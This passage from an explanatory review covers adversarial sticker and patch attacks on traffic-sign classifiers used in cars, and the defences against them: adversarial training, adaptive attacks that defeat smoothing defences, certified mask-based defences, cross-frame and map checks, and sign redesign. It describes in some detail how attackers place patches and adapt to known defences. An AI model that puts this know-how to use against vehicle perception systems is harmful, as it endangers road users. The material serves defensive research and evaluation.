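The reason is probably the set $S$, which in training let the attacker change every pixel, but only slightly. A sticker changes few pixels, but it can turn a red one white. Neither set of changes contains the other, so a network can resist one and still be vulnerable to the other. For example, a classifier that adds up weighted pixels is protected against slight changes only if the sizes of its weights have a small total. A few pixels can still have large weights, and a sticker over them may be enough to change the label.

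### Training with calculated stickers

Wu and colleagues therefore replaced the faint changes in $S$ with a small rectangle that the attacker can put anywhere and fill with any pattern. For each training picture, their program works as follows:

1. Slide a plain grey rectangle over the picture and find the position where it raises the loss most.
2. Run projected gradient descent on the pixels inside the rectangle.
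3. Train the network on the result, with the correct label.

They used a square of 7 by 7 pixels on pictures of 32 by 32, about 5 per cent of the area. A quicker version of the first step tries only the positions where the gradient is largest. The table compares both versions with other defences, including randomised smoothing, which classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and chooses the most common label.

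| Defence | Correct on ordinary signs | Correct on stop signs with stickers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.69% | 25% |
| Training on faint changes | 96.95% | 42.5% |
| Randomised smoothing | 98.22% | 62.5% |
| Training with rectangles, quick search | 95.82% | 84% |
| Training with rectangles, full search | 92.51% | 90.5% |

The full search gave the best protection, but it raised errors on ordinary signs from 1.3 to 7.5 per cent. If all errors counted equally, it would reduce the total only when more than about one sign in twelve carried adversarial stickers. But some errors are more dangerous than others. An attacker would choose a stop sign at a busy junction, and the protected network still read every unaltered stop sign correctly. Even so, as long as attacks are rare, the extra errors on ordinary signs give a carmaker an obvious reason not to use this defence.

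Protection also weakened when the patch was larger than the one used in training. In a separate test on various signs, the quick-search network labelled 90.7 per cent correctly when the patch covered 5 per cent of the picture and 58.7 per cent when it covered 25 per cent. The ordinary network scored 22.5 per cent with the larger patch, so the training still helped. The researchers added all these stickers and patches digitally.

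Shua, David and Sharif (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Through Artifact Design*, later tested the same training against a stronger attack. The fixed sticker positions worked poorly on their images, so their program searched for the four positions where stickers did the most damage, again covering about 5 per cent of the picture. A network trained with rectangles labelled 67.53 per cent of the attacked images correctly. This figure isn't strictly comparable with 90.5 per cent, because they used computer-generated pictures of seven European signs. But part of the defence's earlier success may have come from the attacker's poor choice of positions.

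### Attackers who know the defence

A defence may withstand an attack only because the attacker searched in the wrong place. Somebody who buys a car can study its software, and researchers publish how their defences work, so a fair test has to use an adaptive attack, which is one designed with knowledge of the defence.

*BlurNet* (Raju and Lipasti, 2019) reports such a test on stop signs. Raju and Lipasti had noticed that stickers produce sharp spikes in the maps from a network's first layer. One of their defences penalises the network during training when values in these maps differ from the average of their neighbours, so the network learns filters that smooth the spikes away. They tried every possible wrong label as the attacker's target and reported the success rate for the one that worked best. Against the unprotected network, stickers succeeded on 90 per cent of the pictures. The defence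 lowered this to 10 per cent, even though the attacker had all the network's weights.

The researchers then added the same smoothness penalty to the attacker's calculation, so that it favoured stickers that produced no spikes. The attack's success rate rose from 10 to 47.5 per cent. With a second defence, which penalises differences between adjacent values, it rose only from 17.5 to 20 per cent. A carmaker comparing the two defences without this adaptive test would have chosen the weaker one.

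Raju and Lipasti conclude that the second defence limits the attacker's success to 20 per cent, but testing it with attacks cannot prove a limit, because a stronger attack might succeed more often. Against two other versions of their defence, the adaptive attack succeeded less often than the ordinary one. Its search must therefore have missed better stickers, since it could have used those from the ordinary attack. When the researchers retuned the adaptive attack against one of these versions, its success rate rose from 20 to 35 per cent.

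The two smoothing defences also lowered accuracy on ordinary signs from 91 to about 85 per cent, and neither protected against faint changes to every pixel. Adversarial training on faint changes helped more here than in Wu and colleagues' test. It lowered the stickers' highest success rate to 20 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary signs fell to 77.9 per cent.

*Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2020) found that an attacker with full knowledge of the system could use simple attacks to break most existing defences that clean up the picture before classifying it. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) similarly found that, for detectors, adaptive attacks "can substantially bypass existing defenses". The defence SAC failed easily, while PAD held up. Defences did relatively well if they used randomness or looked for properties that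 a patch needs to work. Randomness makes the attacker's gradients harder to calculate, though an attacker can average over many runs.

Researchers still publish defences without adaptive tests. In 2026, MohajerAnsari and colleagues compared ten defences on German and American signs, using only attacks computed on a different network, and left adaptive attacks to future work. Nine of the ten lowered accuracy in at least one combination of network and attack. For example, compressing the picture as a JPEG raised one network's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points on German signs with stickers but lowered it by 11.8 points on those with shadows.

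The tenth, their own method LAMDA, trains the network to bring its internal description of each picture closer to a text model's encoding of a sentence such as "White sign, red border, number 50". The carmaker can discard the text model after training, so the finished network is no slower. LAMDA raised accuracy under every attack, by 1.0 to 13.2 points. With real stickers on a 35 mph sign, photographed from up to 4.6 metres away, four networks gave the right label in 12 of 16 cases instead of 6.

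These gains need independent confirmation. With LAMDA, all four networks reportedly reach 99.99 per cent accuracy on unaltered German signs. On the official test set that would be about one error each, compared with 32 for the best well-documented score. Such a result could mean that the test images were not fully separate from the training images. Even if the figures are right, Swin-T, the most accurate of the original networks, improved only from 66.9 to 69.1 per cent on signs with stickers.

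### What a certificate for patches guarantees

A certified defence is one whose robustness is proved rather than tested. Chiang and colleagues published the first certified defence against adversarial patches. A later method, PatchCleanser, covers parts of the picture in turn and works with any classifier.

For example, suppose there are four overlapping masks, each of which blanks out part of the picture. They are large enough that any sticker of the permitted size, wherever it is, lies completely under at least one of them. The program classifies ten versions of an unaltered picture of a 50 sign, four with a single mask and six with a pair of masks. If it labels all ten "50", the picture is certified.

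Now an attacker puts a sticker in the area under mask A. With mask A in place, the sticker is invisible, so the classifier receives exactly what it would have received without the sticker, and the label is "50". With B, C or D in place, the sticker may still show and turn the label into "80". The program doesn't know where the sticker is, or whether there is one, so it applies this rule:

1. Classify the picture with each single mask. If all the labels agree, output that label.
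2. If they disagree, take each mask that gave a minority label and add every other mask to it in turn. If the label never changes, output it.
3. If no minority label passes this check, output the majority label.

In the example, mask A's label is in the minority by three to one. But it stays at "50" when the program adds B, C or D, because the sticker remains covered and those pairs all gave "50" on the unaltered picture. The program therefore outputs "50". A false label in the minority can't pass the same check, because adding mask A covers the sticker and changes the label back to "50".

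In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied the method to the German benchmark with 36 masks, which gives 666 single masks and pairs of masks. For a certified picture, the output is correct for every possible pattern and position of the patch, even if the attacker knows the network and the defence. The guarantee holds only for a single square patch that covers at most 2.4 per cent of the picture, with everything else unchanged. If a sign 60 centimetres across filled the picture, the patch could be up to about 9 centimetres wide.

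The guarantee does not cover a larger patch, a shadow, projected light, a faint change to every pixel, or several stickers spread over the sign, like those of Eykholt and colleagues. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020), an earlier defence based on masks, similarly assumes that the attack is confined to one square of limited size, and can handle other shapes only if the defender knows them in advance.

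The method certified almost no sign images when used with an ordinary classifier. A mask large enough to hide a patch can also hide the digits, which makes 30, 50 and 80 signs look the same. With one of the two networks tested, the method certified none of the 651 speed-limit images. Saxena and colleagues therefore trained the networks on images covered by random pairs of the same masks, placed more often over the centre, to teach them to identify a sign from whatever remained visible. The proof still applies after this training because it holds for any classifier. The table gives the results for the better network, a ResNet-50, on 2,000 of the test images.

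| Measure | Ordinary training | Training with masks |
|---|---|---|
| Correct on ordinary signs, no defence | 99.2% | 97.9% |
| Correct on ordinary signs, with defence | 96.1% | 93.7% |
| Certified | 4.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct with calculated patch, no defence | 76.6% | 80.7% |
| Correct with calculated patch, with defence | 74.6% | 85.7% |

An attacker who designed patches around the masks might push accuracy below 85.7 per cent, because Saxena and colleagues computed their patches to fool the undefended network and put them in random positions. But no single patch of the permitted size could push accuracy on these images below 60 per cent. That minimum is a considerable achievement, because in digital tests by Kazoom and colleagues a well-placed patch of similar size made unprotected transformers misread about 90 per cent of German signs.

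The defence is still far from what a car needs. With it, the network misread 6.3 per cent of ordinary signs, about eight times as many as the undefended network with ordinary training and over five times as many as the average person in the German contest. The defence also requires 36 to 666 runs of the network for each picture. At 30 frames a second, that is about 1,100 to 20,000 runs a second for one sign, although a car would not have to check every frame.

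A car on the road also has no way to determine which signs the guarantee covers. To certify a picture, the program needs the unaltered picture and its correct label, which researchers have for a test set but the car does not. A certified accuracy of 60 per cent therefore measures performance on the benchmark and doesn't show which of the car's readings are more reliable.

### Checks outside the classifier

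Some defences look for the patch. *Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (2023) describes one, tested on German signs, that finds a suspicious region and fills it in to match its surroundings before the picture reaches the classifier. If the patch covers a digit, the program has to guess the digit. *Minority Reports Defense* points out that harmless stickers are also common on road signs, so a car that raised an alarm at every sticker would raise many false alarms. An attacker who knows how the program works can also try to compute a patch that it doesn't detect.

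These defences assume a real sign with a small altered part. Ma and colleagues put their patterns on billboards and vans, where there is no sign underneath to recover. They argue that routine inspections of road signs would also miss these patterns. A defence that checks the picture's meaning could detect readable letters or digits in a pattern, but Ma and colleagues' method suppresses such characters.

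Checking for agreement across frames takes less computation. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) counts an attack as real only if it lasts long enough to make the car's tracker drop the object. Its detector raises an alarm when a measure of disagreement stays above a threshold in every frame, so it ignores brief errors that the tracker would correct anyway. Similarly, requiring a sign to stay in view for a minimum time could have prevented a Tesla from stopping for a stop sign that appeared briefly in a billboard advert. Such a requirement also delays the car's response to real signs. At 108 km/h, a car travels 15 metres during a half-second wait.

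A printed sign is harder to catch this way, because it doesn't flicker. In Chen and colleagues' car-park tests, the detector missed the altered stop signs in almost every frame, so its results were consistent but wrong. *AD²* (2026) describes a detector of attacks on self-driving systems that also compares cameras with overlapping views. This should help if the attacker has tampered with one camera's picture, but a sticker on the sign appears in both. Attackers can also aim for consistency. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) describes an attack on driving models that is meant to stay coherent from frame to frame.

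A map is the most independent of these checks, since a sticker can't change it, but a car still needs a rule for when the map and the camera disagree. In *Trust, but Verify*, Lambert and Hays (2022) searched thousands of hours of data from self-driving cars, collected over more than nine months, for places where the road no longer matched the map. Real changes were so rare that they had to train their detection program largely on artificially altered maps. Adversarial signs are presumably rarer still. If so, most disagreements come from an outdated map or an ordinary misreading, and a car that always treated the camera as under attack would usually be wrong. This is another reason to let the camera lower the mapped limit but not raise it.

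### Signs that are easier to tell apart

Road authorities decide what signs look like, so they could choose designs that are harder to attack. Shua and colleagues extended adversarial training so that the defender chooses the design of the signs as well as the network's weights. For each of seven warning and prohibition signs, their program first picked the best of several symbols, such as different drawings of a bicycle. It then attacked pictures of the sign, shifted the symbol's colour slightly to reduce the loss, and continued training. After several hundred rounds, the symbols had strong colours that differed from sign to sign.

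Redesigning the signs raised accuracy against the four stickers from 67.53 to 83.86 per cent. Against faint changes of up to 8 brightness steps, accuracy rose from 49.25 to 74.43 per cent with a network trained for that attack. Unlike most defences, redesign did not reduce accuracy on unaltered signs, which rose from 95.81 to 97.11 per cent in the sticker experiment. Most of the benefit came from the new colours.

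The researchers also tested whether people could read the new signs, in an online study with 108 participants. Average accuracy was 94 per cent for the usual signs, 93 per cent for those designed to resist stickers and 90 per cent for those designed to resist faint changes. The participants saw a key to the signs first and were not driving, so the study provides little evidence of how quickly a driver would recognise an unfamiliar colour. Colour-blind drivers would also get less help from colour than a network does.

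The seven signs did not include speed limits, which differ only in their digits and are the main concern in many attacks. A second study, *RED* (2024), redesigned speed-limit and stop signs and tested printed versions photographed at different distances and times of day. It reports strong results against stickers and against patches of several shapes. But no carmaker can adopt this defence alone, because authorities would have to replace signs across whole countries. For years, cars would have to read both old and new designs.

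### What the rules require of carmakers

The European rules for speed assistance include no test with adversarial signs, and their performance requirements need not hold for signs with significant vandalism.

Cybersecurity rules are broader but less specific. UN Regulation No. 155, which applies to new cars in Europe, requires a carmaker to identify the risks of attack on its vehicles, reduce them, and show the approval authority how. The standard ISO/SAE 21434 sets out the engineering process for this. Neither requires a test on altered signs or sets a minimum accuracy under attack. A carmaker could presumably comply by assessing the risk from stickers on signs and concluding that it is low.

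A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers dangers that arise when nothing in the car is broken, for example when a camera performs poorly in glare. It excludes cybersecurity threats. A maker may therefore assess a sign hidden by dirt under one standard and a sign altered by an attacker under another, even though the car may misread both signs in the same way.

The European Union's AI Act lists adversarial examples among the attacks that high-risk systems must withstand where appropriate. It affects approved vehicles only indirectly, because the Commission must take such requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. The global rules of June 2026 for automated driving may matter more, because their standard is a competent human driver. If a car drove past a stop sign because of a sticker that any driver would ignore, it would arguably fall short of that standard.
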